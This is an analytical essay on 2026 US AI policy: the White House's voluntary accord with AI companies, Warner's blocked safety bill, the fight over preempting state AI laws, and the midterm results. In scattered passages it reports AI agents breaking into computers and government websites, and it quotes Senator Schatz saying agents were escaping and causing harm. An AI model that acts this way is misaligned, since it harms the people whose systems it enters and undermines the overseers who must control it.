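The text largely supports this criticism. The companies promised to monitor "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", which lets each company decide what else to include. Each also decides what its controls should achieve, and apparently who audits them and how often. The companies are less free to choose how to structure their oversight, since a company that never set up a board committee would clearly have broken its promise.

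David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was more favorable. In a post on X, he credited Trump with getting the companies to take responsibility for making AI safe. Basu took this to mean that Sacks thought the job was done. Robles reported that Vice President Vance also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump had made the economic argument in a June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), where he credited the country's lead in AI partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

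Sacks has a point about responsibility. The companies understand their own models better than any regulator does, and they would have to build most of the controls themselves even under a strict law. The accord was available immediately, while the senators had spent weeks on a bill without agreeing on its terms. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned," and companies have commercial reasons to keep their promises, because customers may leave a developer whose models break into other people's computers.

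But competition also gives companies a reason to cut corners. OpenAI executives, for example, reportedly dismissed employees' warnings so that releases would stay on schedule. A board committee could help if it let worried employees raise concerns without going through the executives. It would help much less if the directors cared about the schedule as much as the executives did, and the accord gives nobody outside the company the right to find out whether they do.

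Earlier pledges are another reason for doubt. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised President Biden they would test their models before release, partly with the help of independent experts. That month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum to develop best practices for safety, much as the accord's signatories have now promised to do. These efforts may have prevented some accidents, but not the break-ins of 2026.

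Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). None of the reported commitments lets one company inspect another, and rivals would be reluctant to open their laboratories to each other. Regular meetings might still let them put some pressure on one another.

A moral obligation also needs someone who will object when a company ignores it. Trump is the only signatory from outside the industry, and he has close ties to some of the others. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The public may be harder to satisfy, since 73 percent of respondents to a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in the same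 article worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

Wheeler has the stronger argument about whether the accord is enough, and two signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, seem to agree with part of it, since each called the accord "a start". But Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

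Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not say who would serve on it or what it could do. If the board could read the auditors' reports and publish its conclusions, that would address much of Wheeler's objection. But the companies could refuse to hand over those reports unless Congress gave the board the power to demand them.

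## 29 September 2026: Johnson at the White House and a blocked bill in the Senate

No member of Congress signed the accord, but Speaker Mike Johnson stood beside the executives at the White House and presented it to the press. On the Senate floor the same day, Ted Cruz blocked a Democratic bill that would have imposed mandatory safety rules. Roll Call covered both events in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The headline describes the House leadership better than it does the Senate, where members of both parties wanted binding rules but could not agree on them or get a vote.

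### Johnson promises "steady hands"

Johnson had lunch with Trump, several cabinet members and executives including Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. He then spoke to reporters in the White House driveway. His office published his remarks as *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026).

"I've urged this meeting for weeks," Johnson said. He told reporters that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel on this" and would "continue to assess and further deliberate in the days ahead". He did not commit to a bill or say what one should contain. The Senate left Washington that week, and Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat behind the blocked bill, expected Congress to stay away until after the election on 3 November.

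Johnson said the task was to balance the public's gains from AI, the country's lead over China and product safety. He left safety to the companies, which he called "fiercely dedicated" to it. He mentioned "consequences" for companies that fell short, but without a new law these could come only from existing law or from unhappy customers and investors.

Trump joined him a few moments later. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He told Gold and Talcott that "there should be tremendous self-regulation".

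Johnson almost certainly did not sign the accord himself, although he said in his remarks that "we have just formally signed a new document". Roll Call describes the signers as the president and the technology executives, and Lau and colleagues list only Trump and the leaders of six companies. Johnson's "we" probably referred to the people at the meeting, which he had pushed for and attended. He announced the result before the White House released the text.

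Johnson's signature would not have bound the House, because a Speaker cannot promise how members will vote or commit the next Speaker. But it might have mattered politically, because after signing the accord, with its sentence about future laws, he would have found it harder to keep such a law off the House floor.

### What Warner's bill would do

Warner's bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*). Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced it on 24 September with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, according to a Schatz press release carried by Targeted News Service. Warner had planned to ask the Senate to pass it that day (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*), but he did not ask until 29 September, when the bill still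 had no number.

The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set technical standards and security controls that AI developers would have to follow. Frontier developers would also have to:

- put safety plans in place
- give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident poses an imminent threat to national security

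A company that wanted to release a model on 1 December would have to give the board access to it by 17 October. The board's staff could spend those six weeks testing whether the model helps people build weapons or break into computers. Roll Call's account of the bill does not mention a power to block a release. If the board found a danger that its standards did not cover, it might have to rely on persuasion, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order.

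Warner told the Senate that his request was "as pared down as possible". He had already introduced a larger bill, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. That bill would require developers to register their frontier models and give the weights to the National Security Agency (NSA) at least 21 days before release. A company that failed to comply would owe at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available. The NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, would run a test-bed, and the government would keep databases of AI incidents.

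The September bill gives the government more than twice as long with each model but moves the review to a civilian department. It may also require less of developers, depending on what "access" means. If developers had to hand over a model's weights, the agency would hold the whole model and become a target for thieves. "Access" could also mean letting government testers question the model on the company's own computers. Companies would accept that more readily, but testers would find it harder to check whether someone who stole the model could remove its safeguards by retraining it.

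Warner's bill would give a company whose software broke into a hospital's records a month to tell the federal government, unless the break-in threatened national security. That is surprisingly long compared with California's 15 days and the 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. The bill apparently left state laws in place, which Cruz complained about, so the company would still have to report to the states by their earlier deadlines.

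### How one senator stopped it

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which would have passed the bill on the spot without a recorded vote. Cruz objected, which ended the request.

Warner, Schatz and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, tried to pass the bill without a vote, although Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, writes that they tried to force one. Most senators therefore never had to say where they stood, and the outcome shows only that at least one was opposed. Warner must have expected an objection, since Cruz was writing a competing bill. Part of the purpose was probably to make a Republican object in public five weeks before an election.

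Warner can ask for unanimous consent on the bill again, and he said two days later that he would keep pushing it. The Senate passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and IRS customer service, so Republicans were not simply refusing to help a Democrat before the election.

Cruz also has power over the ordinary route. A bill like this one would probably go to the Commerce Committee, and as its chairman he largely decides which bills it considers. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* reports that the Senate sent Josh Hawley's bill for mandatory federal testing to the committee on 29 September 2025. By 29 September 2026, the committee had not acted on that bill or on Cruz's own AI safety bill.

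### Cruz's reasons

Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was still working on a catastrophic-risk bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. He objected to Warner's bill because of who would hold the power, what would happen to state laws and how quickly the Senate was moving.

He said the bill would give too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". Companies can usually challenge a federal agency's decision in court already, so he may have wanted a judge to approve an order before it took effect. His worry about the board's authority is reasonable, because the board would write the standards and also examine the models. But federal agencies often do both. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, sets safety standards for aircraft and decides whether new designs meet them. Warner could probably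 have met the objection by adding faster or earlier court review.

The disagreement over state laws is harder to settle. Cruz said federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". His draft would trade new federal powers for preemption, while Warner offered only the powers. If Cruz had let the bill through, he would have given up his best means of getting Democrats to accept limits on state laws. That probably explains his objection better than the board's powers do, since his own draft would also have let the government block unsafe models.

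Cruz also told the Senate that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner" and that both sides had to be involved. He had a point about haste, because the bill was five days old, no committee had amended it, and unanimous consent would have let it pass without changes. A mistake in, say, the definition of a frontier developer would have gone straight to the House. But he was poorly placed to complain about closed lawmaking. Three senators were negotiating his own draft in private and had published no text, and in 2025 he had rewritten the moratorium on state AI laws only days before the Senate voted on it.

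Cruz also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, which was an argument against slowing American companies down. A 45-day wait would slow them somewhat, though a company could shorten the delay by letting the board start work during the final tests it has to run before release anyway.

### Two more blocked bills

Warner's bill was one of two AI safety bills that Republican senators stopped from moving quickly in September, according to Lau and colleagues. The other was probably John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill. *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill* (Mark, 2026), a post on Investment Watch Blog, reported on 20 September that the Senate had blocked Kennedy's attempt to speed up his bill. The blog is a weak source, but its report is consistent with Kennedy's plan to ask for unanimous consent and with Lau and colleagues' count of two bills.

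If this is the right bill, Republicans also blocked a proposal from their own party that would have required much less of companies than Warner's. Kennedy's bill would not have created a board or required anyone to test a model before release. Its failure suggests that narrowing a bill is not enough to pass it by unanimous consent, because any one of the 100 senators can still object.

The day after he stopped Warner, Cruz blocked a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relying on a Politico report, says he alone objected to her bill letting people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. In 2025 Blackburn had demanded national protections before Congress suspended any state laws, and a federal right to sue over deepfakes looks like one of them. Cruz may have had good reasons to dislike her text, but blocking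 it left her with the same argument against preemption that had helped defeat his moratorium.

### Senators who did not follow party lines

Schatz argued on the floor that standards had to be mandatory because the companies were about to sell shares to the public. He asked whether firms "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves or maximize the value of those sales. The argument is a good one for the months before a sale, when admitting to a serious problem could cost a company billions of dollars. It applies less clearly afterwards, because a public company has to disclose some of its risks, and its share price would fall if one of its models caused a disaster.

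He also told reporters the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, and should otherwise take up the issue in the lame-duck session. In an interview with Grube shortly after the floor attempt, he called AI perhaps the most transformative technology in human history and said AI agents were already escaping and causing real harm.

Kim was more willing to credit the companies, mentioning the steps some of them had taken as well as the incidents they had disclosed. He said Warner's bill could "be part of a comprehensive approach", and seems to have seen it as a start, as Warner did. Warner said that if Congress didn't get safety right, it might miss the chance to deal with AI's effects on jobs, national security and legal responsibility for what agents do.

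Hawley, a Republican, was closer to these Democrats than to Cruz. In a Washington Post op-ed published that day, he called on national security grounds for mandatory testing of models before release. Roll Call reported that he was also planning a bill on AI companies' legal liability. His 2025 testing bill would fine violators at least $1 million a day, ten times the minimum in Warner's larger bill. Two weeks earlier, he and Richard Blumenthal had been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

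Hawley and Warner still disagreed about who should do the testing, as had the senators discussing the Cruz draft. Hawley's bill would give the job to the Energy Department, while Warner had switched his preference from the NSA to the Commerce Department. This disagreement should be easier to settle than the one over whether testing should be compulsory.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina was closer to Johnson's position. He doubted that one meeting could solve the problem and said it was "more a matter of getting the process started". He wanted the industry to work out rules it could accept, and perhaps certification similar to the international standards for quality management. Under those standards, an outside auditor checks that a company has sound procedures and follows them. Such a certificate is weak evidence that a particular product is safe, and the audits in the accord have the same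 weakness.

Tillis also expected state legislatures to be "instructed by what we're doing here". That sounds more like persuading the states than overriding them. It is an odd position for the only senator who voted to keep the 2025 moratorium, though that vote may have been a mistake.

Warner told the Senate that he had not talked to anyone in either party "that doesn't think we need to move". He may well have been right, because even Cruz and Tillis wanted some kind of action. But "move" could mean compulsory testing to Hawley, preemption to Cruz and a voluntary certificate to Tillis, so a senator could agree with Warner and still vote against every bill then on offer.

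### Was Congress in the back seat?

Roll Call's description is easy to defend. Congress had passed no general AI safety law, and the Speaker spent the day promoting a pledge between the president and six companies. Trump had also taken the lead on 19 September, when he announced that he would create an "AI Force" and soon appoint an AI czar to oversee the technology's development, while promising not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.

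Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in mid-September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. The FRONTIER Act would settle many questions that the accord leaves open. Congress was ahead of the White House in working out what AI oversight might look like, but it had not put any of these plans to a vote.

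Johnson explained this by saying that consensus in Congress had been "elusive" and that the technology kept overtaking lawmakers' work. He had set up a bipartisan House task force in February 2024, and that December it published principles and ideas for legislation. A bipartisan Senate group had issued its own 31-page statement in May 2024. Johnson said much of this work "has now been rendered obsolete" because the leading laboratories were so far ahead.

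He is partly right. In 2024 few lawmakers worried about AI agents breaking into government websites during a test, so any detailed safety rules from that year would need revision. But newer models have changed the dispute over state laws much less. The House task force described preemption as one tool Congress could use and recommended further study of existing rules, and Congress still has not decided whether to preempt state laws.

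The speed of change is also an argument for Warner's approach. If a statute goes out of date within two years, Congress can let an expert body update the details, as Warner's board would do with its technical standards. Cruz objected to giving the board so much authority. Together, the two Republicans' arguments leave little room for binding rules, because Johnson thinks the technology moves too fast for Congress and Cruz does not trust an agency to keep up with it. A statute could avoid some of this problem by requiring companies to publish safety plans and follow them, as California's does, because the plans can change along with the models.

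Johnson's point about consensus is stronger in the Senate, where an ordinary bill needs support from both parties and three senators had failed to agree on one after weeks of talks. In the House a simple majority is enough. Three Republicans and three Democrats had sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and one of them, Jay Obernolte, had led Johnson's task force with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Johnson could have urged the House committees to take up the bill and then scheduled a vote, but he had not tried to find out whether it would pass. It had opponents in both parties and might have lost.

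He also praised the meeting for building consensus in an industry that he said had struggled to agree. Congress does not need the industry's agreement to pass a law, and OpenAI had already asked for safety legislation.

Trump did not shut Congress out. He could veto a bill, and his opposition made Republicans less willing to support one, but he could not stop either chamber from voting. Johnson was at the lunch because he wanted the meeting to happen, and he chose to endorse a voluntary pledge without an accompanying bill. Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar had tried to legislate but could not settle their differences. Warner, Schatz, Kim and Hawley can fairly say they were kept out, though by other senators rather than by Trump.

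Waiting also hurt Johnson's own side. He had supported preemption in 2025, but the accord left state laws in force. Until Congress passed a preemption statute, California could enforce SB 53 and other states could pass laws of their own. Supporters' next chance to pass a bill was the lame-duck session.

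## October 2026: warnings of a new moratorium

The White House accord left every state AI law in force, but it gave supporters of preemption a new argument. A senator who wanted to stop states from regulating AI could now cite six companies' promises to set up controls and audits as a replacement for state laws. In October 2026, the reasons to expect a new moratorium were mostly inferences from this argument and from what supporters of preemption had tried before. The closest thing to a reported plan dates from June, when the White House was negotiating a different deal with Congress.

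### What Mowshowitz wanted in return for preemption

Zvi Mowshowitz gave the White House's March proposals a mixed welcome in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a post in his AI newsletter. He noted that they were only a four-page outline, and with the rest of the post's title, "My Offer Is (Still Almost) Nothing", he signalled that he would concede very little. But he liked that the White House had accepted that Congress makes policy by passing laws, and that Washington needs its own policy if it wants to forbid the states'. He also read the framework as an admission that adding a ban on all state AI laws to a few child safety rules was not politically workable.

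Mowshowitz hesitated over the FRONTIER Act even though it offered more. In *AI #179 Part 2*, he described the bill as essentially SB 53 and the RAISE Act turned into federal law, with a new emergency shutdown power. He worried about enforcement, which would fall to an Under Secretary for AI Security appointed by the commerce secretary. The bill would shut out CAISI, the department's existing AI safety office. If the under secretary had no interest in enforcing the rules, or the enforcement system was not ready, nobody else could step in, because the states would have permanently lost their powers. Mowshowitz was "loathe to accept permanent preemption" and would want a lot in return. He also noted that the bill would not require companies to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level.

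His objection is broader than the usual complaint about a moratorium because it applies even to a bill with a real federal standard. It would be somewhat weaker if the preemption expired after a few years, since the states could then act where the administration had not.

Mowshowitz made both arguments before the accord existed. His newsletter of 29 October, *AI #192* (2026), discusses a run of computer break-ins that he calls "The Hackening". They had done no major damage so far because most of the important ones were carried out by red teamers and white hats, who break into systems to expose their weaknesses. He did not expect that to last: "We are playing on borrowed time." Someone who believes that is unlikely to think the companies' promises have solved the problem. But he was writing about security, not predicting what Congress would do.

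### The trade reported in June

The White House was already looking for something to offer in exchange for preemption. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported on 10 June that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing three federal measures:

- the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make online platforms take reasonable care to protect minors from certain harms
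- the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI copies of their voice and likeness
- a federal age verification requirement

Free speech groups objected. They would naturally oppose age checks, because a website usually can't identify children without checking adults too.

The offer seems designed for Marsha Blackburn, who in 2025 wanted national protections for children and musicians in place before Congress suspended any state laws. Winning her over would remove one of the moratorium's most effective Republican critics. It would not bring the Democratic votes needed to overcome a filibuster, though some Democrats also support the child safety and likeness bills.

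It is also close to what Mowshowitz thought the White House had given up on in March. The three measures go beyond "a few child safety rules", but none of them addresses catastrophic risk. If the trade covered frontier laws, California would lose SB 53, which makes developers plan for disasters, and gain a law about social media's effects on teenagers. For frontier safety, this would have almost the same effect as a bare moratorium.

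In June, critics could easily point to this gap. After 29 September, supporters could reply that the accord filled it. Congress would then protect children by statute and leave frontier safety to the companies. This combination is an inference, since Stan's report came more than three months before the accord, but it is more plausible than a repeat of the 2025 moratorium because it would give hesitant Republicans actual laws to vote for.

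Cruz did not act as though such a deal was close. The day after the signing, he blocked Blackburn's bill on AI deepfakes, which partly overlapped with the June offer.

### From a pledge to a moratorium

The argument that the accord could lead to a new moratorium has three steps:

1. The accord's supporters claim that the companies now have safety under control.
2. State safety laws then look unnecessary.
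3. Congress can therefore block those laws without passing binding rules of its own.

Trump himself made the claim about safety, calling the accord "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection", according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). Bolt (2026) presented the signing as a safety achievement for the president in *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord*, published on the conservative site Townhall. CBS News was more careful, calling the standards voluntary in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also described the companies' commitments as voluntary in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

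Two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, then undercut the claim by telling British lawmakers in mid-October that voluntary pledges were not enough and that AI rules should be binding, according to a Wired report that Linford (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold*. An American company risks less by calling for regulation abroad than by calling for it in Washington. But OpenAI had also asked Congress for safety legislation in September, so any senator who cited the accord as a reason not to legislate would have to explain why a company that signed it disagreed.

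Linford also cites a Reuters report that both laboratories had sought control over what their outside evaluators publish. Some control can be justified, for example to keep cyberattack instructions out of a public report. But the accord depends on outside evaluators to show that companies are keeping their promises. If a company can remove embarrassing findings as well as dangerous ones, the public has little reason to believe safety is under control.

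The accord does even less to make state AI laws look unnecessary, because most of them deal with other problems. A company's promise to monitor its frontier models doesn't help a worker whose employer uses an algorithm to decide whom to fire, or a parent worried about a companion chatbot. The accord overlaps most with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but those laws require companies to publish safety documents and report incidents to a government, which the accord's known terms do not.

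State officials didn't act as though the companies had settled the matter. Gavin Newsom signed 13 AI bills the day after the accord. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that 26 state attorneys general from both parties had urged Congress to pass laws on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competition. Chen's outlet is obscure, so the report warrants some caution. If it is right, the attorneys general wanted binding federal rules, but we still don't know whether they would have accepted preemption in exchange. In 2025, many of their colleagues had offered to help Congress write a federal law while firmly opposing a moratorium.

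States had also been ignoring pressure from Trump for most of the year. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly regulating AI, six months after he had warned them not to.

The accord made a moratorium without federal standards easier to propose but hardly easier to pass. Democrats who had refused in 2025 to give up state laws without getting anything in return were unlikely to give them up for a promise made to Trump. Maria Cantwell opposed preemption in exchange for a weak federal standard, even one set by statute. Blackburn had asked for laws rather than pledges. When Cruz explained on 29 September why federal standards must deal with the patchwork of state laws, he was still working on a bill that would add federal powers over dangerous models. Neither he nor the White House, in its reported June offer, was seeking preemption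 without offering something in return.

A warning about a bare moratorium was therefore weaker than one about preemption paired with federal rules that were thin, unenforced or on other subjects. Mowshowitz's criticisms fit the second danger well.

### Who would push, and when

After the moratorium's defeat in 2025, Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reported that Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, still meant to get federal preemption another way, and that Cruz had made similar comments. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation of new technology, said, "we're just getting started". Supporters of preemption tried to use the defense bill that November. Guthrie chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, so he could help decide whether preemption advances with or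 without federal safety rules.

The 2026 election gave supporters of preemption a deadline. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026), published on 2 October, reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm reception at the White House. An executive who expected Democrats to take over in January had good reason to want preemption settled in the lame-duck session. But Democrats who expected the same could refuse to trade away state laws weeks before they hoped to control the committees. The deadline therefore made an attempt at preemption more likely but did little to improve its chances of passing.

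The defense bill was again the obvious route. In November 2025, when nobody had published a text, LawAI reasoned that a last-minute addition to a must-pass bill might resemble the moratorium the Senate had just rejected. This was a reasonable guess, because a ban on state laws can fit on a page, while a federal safety standard needs definitions, deadlines and an agency to enforce it. However, some of the proposals circulating that month reportedly included a narrow set of federal rules.

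By October 2026, the FRONTIER Act was already written and had sponsors from both parties. Congressional leaders who wanted a serious standard alongside preemption could attach it to the defense bill, which made lack of time a weaker excuse for attaching only the preemption clause.

A ban that offered nothing in return was also harder to defend politically than it had been in 2025. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* argued in the spring of 2026 that a backlash against data centers and other symbols of AI was putting the administration at odds with its own voters. It said the government's sales pitch, summed up as "get rich and beat China", had impressed few people outside venture capital. Republican members of Congress who had seen this backlash at home would probably want something in exchange for giving up their states' laws.

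### The case for preemption

The most common argument is that complying with many different state laws is expensive. A company that offers an AI product nationwide may have to follow the laws of 50 states, hire lawyers to read each new statute and change its product when two of them differ. Much of this cost is fixed, so it is a far heavier burden for a start-up with ten employees than for Google. Chen argues similarly that, for safety rules in general, the largest laboratories can absorb compliance costs that smaller rivals cannot.

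The cost of state AI laws has rarely been measured directly, but an estimate from privacy law illustrates what supporters of preemption fear. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favors light regulation of technology, estimated that 50 separate state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. Most states had not passed the laws this projection assumed. The estimate cannot be applied to AI, where SB 53 covers only a handful of companies and mainly requires them to publish documents.

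Counts of state bills can mislead in the same way. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, a number that supporters of preemption often cite. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that 38 states adopted or enacted that year. Roughly nine in ten bills therefore had no legal effect, and some of the measures that succeeded concern only a state's own use of AI.

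The laws on frontier models also differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests. New York rewrote its act to resemble California's, and a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in both states. Colorado replaced its law, the one critics attacked most often, before it took effect. Supporters of preemption can fairly reply that companies spend money following bills that never pass, and that small differences in wording matter a great deal to a lawyer who must certify compliance. They can also argue that Congress should act before 50 legislatures have built systems that are hard to dismantle. This last argument is the strongest because it doesn't depend on the present laws being especially expensive.

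Another argument for preemption is that without it, one state can set AI policy for people who have no vote there. About one in nine Americans lives in California, and no large AI company can afford to leave the state. Training a separate model for California would be wasteful, so a California rule on training could decide what people in Texas get to use. This can be a bad way to make national policy even though the Constitution does not automatically forbid it. In 2023 the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pigs.

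How much this matters depends on the kind of rule. If California makes a developer publish its safety plan, Texans can read the plan too and nobody has to change the model. A rule that a model must refuse certain questions would affect Texans much more. The objection also applies to conservative states. Texas bans AI systems built for certain purposes, and Florida asked a court to restrict OpenAI's development of new models, which would affect users everywhere. Federal law is the right answer to a state rule that effectively governs the whole country, but this is an argument for Congress to decide the issue itself, and a moratorium only stops California from deciding it.

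Supporters also argue that the United States could lose its lead over China in a technology with obvious military uses if American companies have to spend time and money on dozens of state laws while their Chinese competitors deal with one national government. People who see the race with China as the greatest danger from AI may find even a small delay unacceptable.

This argument is weak against current state laws because they cause very little delay. Writing a safety plan takes a few employees some weeks and doesn't require months of a laboratory's computing time. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 because of its own safety concerns, and that pause probably delayed the company more than every existing state law. China also regulates AI, for example by requiring companies to register public chatbots and submit them to security reviews. The argument would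 be much stronger against a state law that required months of testing before release.

National security is the best reason for a federal role. The federal government has the secret intelligence, the weapons laboratories and the people with clearance to use them. Platformer reported that in the spring of 2026 the National Security Agency was using an advanced AI model to search for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. No state agency has comparable expertise. A state official who received a detailed report about a model's ability to design a nuclear weapon might not know how serious it was. Keeping copies of the report in several state capitals would also give spies more places to steal it from.

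This is a good argument for federal testing, which a moratorium alone would not provide, but not for every kind of preemption. Congress could require national laboratories to test models and still let California collect ordinary incident reports. It could also stop states from handling weapons information, as the Senate draft seemed intended to do, and leave the rest of their laws in place.

The national security argument therefore supports a narrow ceiling on rules about catastrophic risk. The cost argument supports a much broader one, because the state laws most likely to burden an ordinary start-up concern hiring, chatbots and consumer disclosures. A bill like the FRONTIER Act would leave nearly all of those laws in place, so it would give small companies almost no relief from the patchwork of state rules. Supporters who use both arguments can make their coalition sound more united than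 it would be once someone published legislative text.

### The case for keeping state laws

Opponents of preemption often describe states as testing grounds, where one state tries a rule and others copy it if it works. AI legislation offers some support for this. California's SB 53 relied on companies' published plans. Illinois legislators then passed SB 315, which adds outside audits of whether a company follows its own plan. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that the June draft of the Great American AI Act went further by having auditors also judge whether the plan was good enough. The federal proposal may have been better because two states had worked on the problem first.

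Colorado's experience supports the same conclusion, though it is a less favorable example. The state could drop its duty of care within weeks of being sued, but a similar mistake in a federal statute would have been harder to correct.

The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory normally contains its experiments. When California regulates a model that people use in every state, no unaffected group remains for comparison, and a bad rule can affect everyone before other states learn from it. The argument works best for rules on local uses of AI, such as limits on automated firing, where a state can compare its employers with those in neighboring states.

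A simpler reason to keep state laws is that states act faster. In September 2026, Congress debated AI safety without passing anything, while California enacted rules on auditors, frontier evaluation and children's chatbots. States can also revise their laws sooner when the technology changes. But a law passed quickly can still be slow to protect people, and California's evaluators of frontier models are not due until 2028. Cruz also criticized Mark Warner's five-day-old bill for the same haste that opponents of preemption admire in state legislatures.

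Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* argues that Democrats and Republicans both have strong reasons to support state laws, and mentions Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican who wants to regulate AI in his state. It warns of "creeping polarization", in which Democrats attack AI companies and Republicans defend them by reflex. The 2025 votes and letters are evidence of bipartisan support in the states, where Republican governors and attorneys general helped stop the moratorium. The parties were already further apart in Congress, because preemption was mainly a Republican demand.

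The most serious objection is that Congress might remove the state laws and never replace them. Supporters of a temporary moratorium answer that it would give Congress time to write a national law, and perhaps a reason. But it could just as easily remove the reason, because companies already free of state rules would not need a federal law to override them, and people who want protection would have lost their main bargaining chip. Congress has made a temporary ban permanent before. In 1998 it imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, which it kept extending and made permanent in 2016.

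Pairing preemption with a federal standard meets this objection only if the standard is strong and enforced. Transformer thought the June draft could become an extremely strong bill, because an aide to Lori Trahan said the final version would make companies do whatever their auditors considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. For someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk, getting that requirement in exchange for preemption might be a good trade, since no state had gone as far. But Mowshowitz found that much of the bill as introduced was not very binding.

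Neither version protected the public against delay, because both would have displaced state laws on the day of enactment and left the audits until later. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state law in force until the federal rule that replaces it takes effect. Companies would have to follow the state rules, as they already do, for another year or two. If the commerce secretary never issued the federal rules, SB 53 would remain in effect.

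## After the midterms: proposals that keep stronger state laws

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. On 19 November, members of the House released two plans for frontier AI rules that would leave states free to set stricter ones, the opposite of what supporters of preemption had wanted since 2025. But the new majorities do not take over until 3 January 2027. Even then, most bills will need some Republican votes in the Senate, and all will need Trump's signature unless Congress overrides his veto.

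### What the election changed

In mid-November, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client advisory from the law firm WilmerHale, put the next House at 256 Democrats and 169 Republicans and the next Senate at 55 Democrats and 44 Republicans, with a few races still open. In that Senate, a preemption bill backed by every Republican would need at least 15 Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster, compared with seven in late 2025.

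Supporters of preemption will also lose control of the agenda. Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, will decide which bills reach the House floor. Maria Cantwell, who opposes preempting state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard, is in line to take over the Senate Commerce Committee from Ted Cruz. Cruz can still block requests for unanimous consent, as he did with Mark Warner's bill, but he will no longer decide which AI bills the committee considers.

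AI's role in the result is less clear. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Both views could be right, because a voter angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills may have planned to vote Democratic anyway.

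Campaign money did little for preemption. AI-focused political groups spent $72.3 million, according to Gage, including $27.9 million from the side that wants light regulation. That side's main network, Leading the Future, wants one federal law to preempt state laws. It lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered, according to Hashim, who expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less from now on. But Democrats had such a good year that one loss is weak evidence of how the money could affect an ordinary election.

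Democrats can also investigate without Trump's signature or any Republican votes. WilmerHale expects them to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how companies test their models before release. It also expects questions about the Commerce Department's AI safety office, CAISI (now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), and the effects of staffing changes there.

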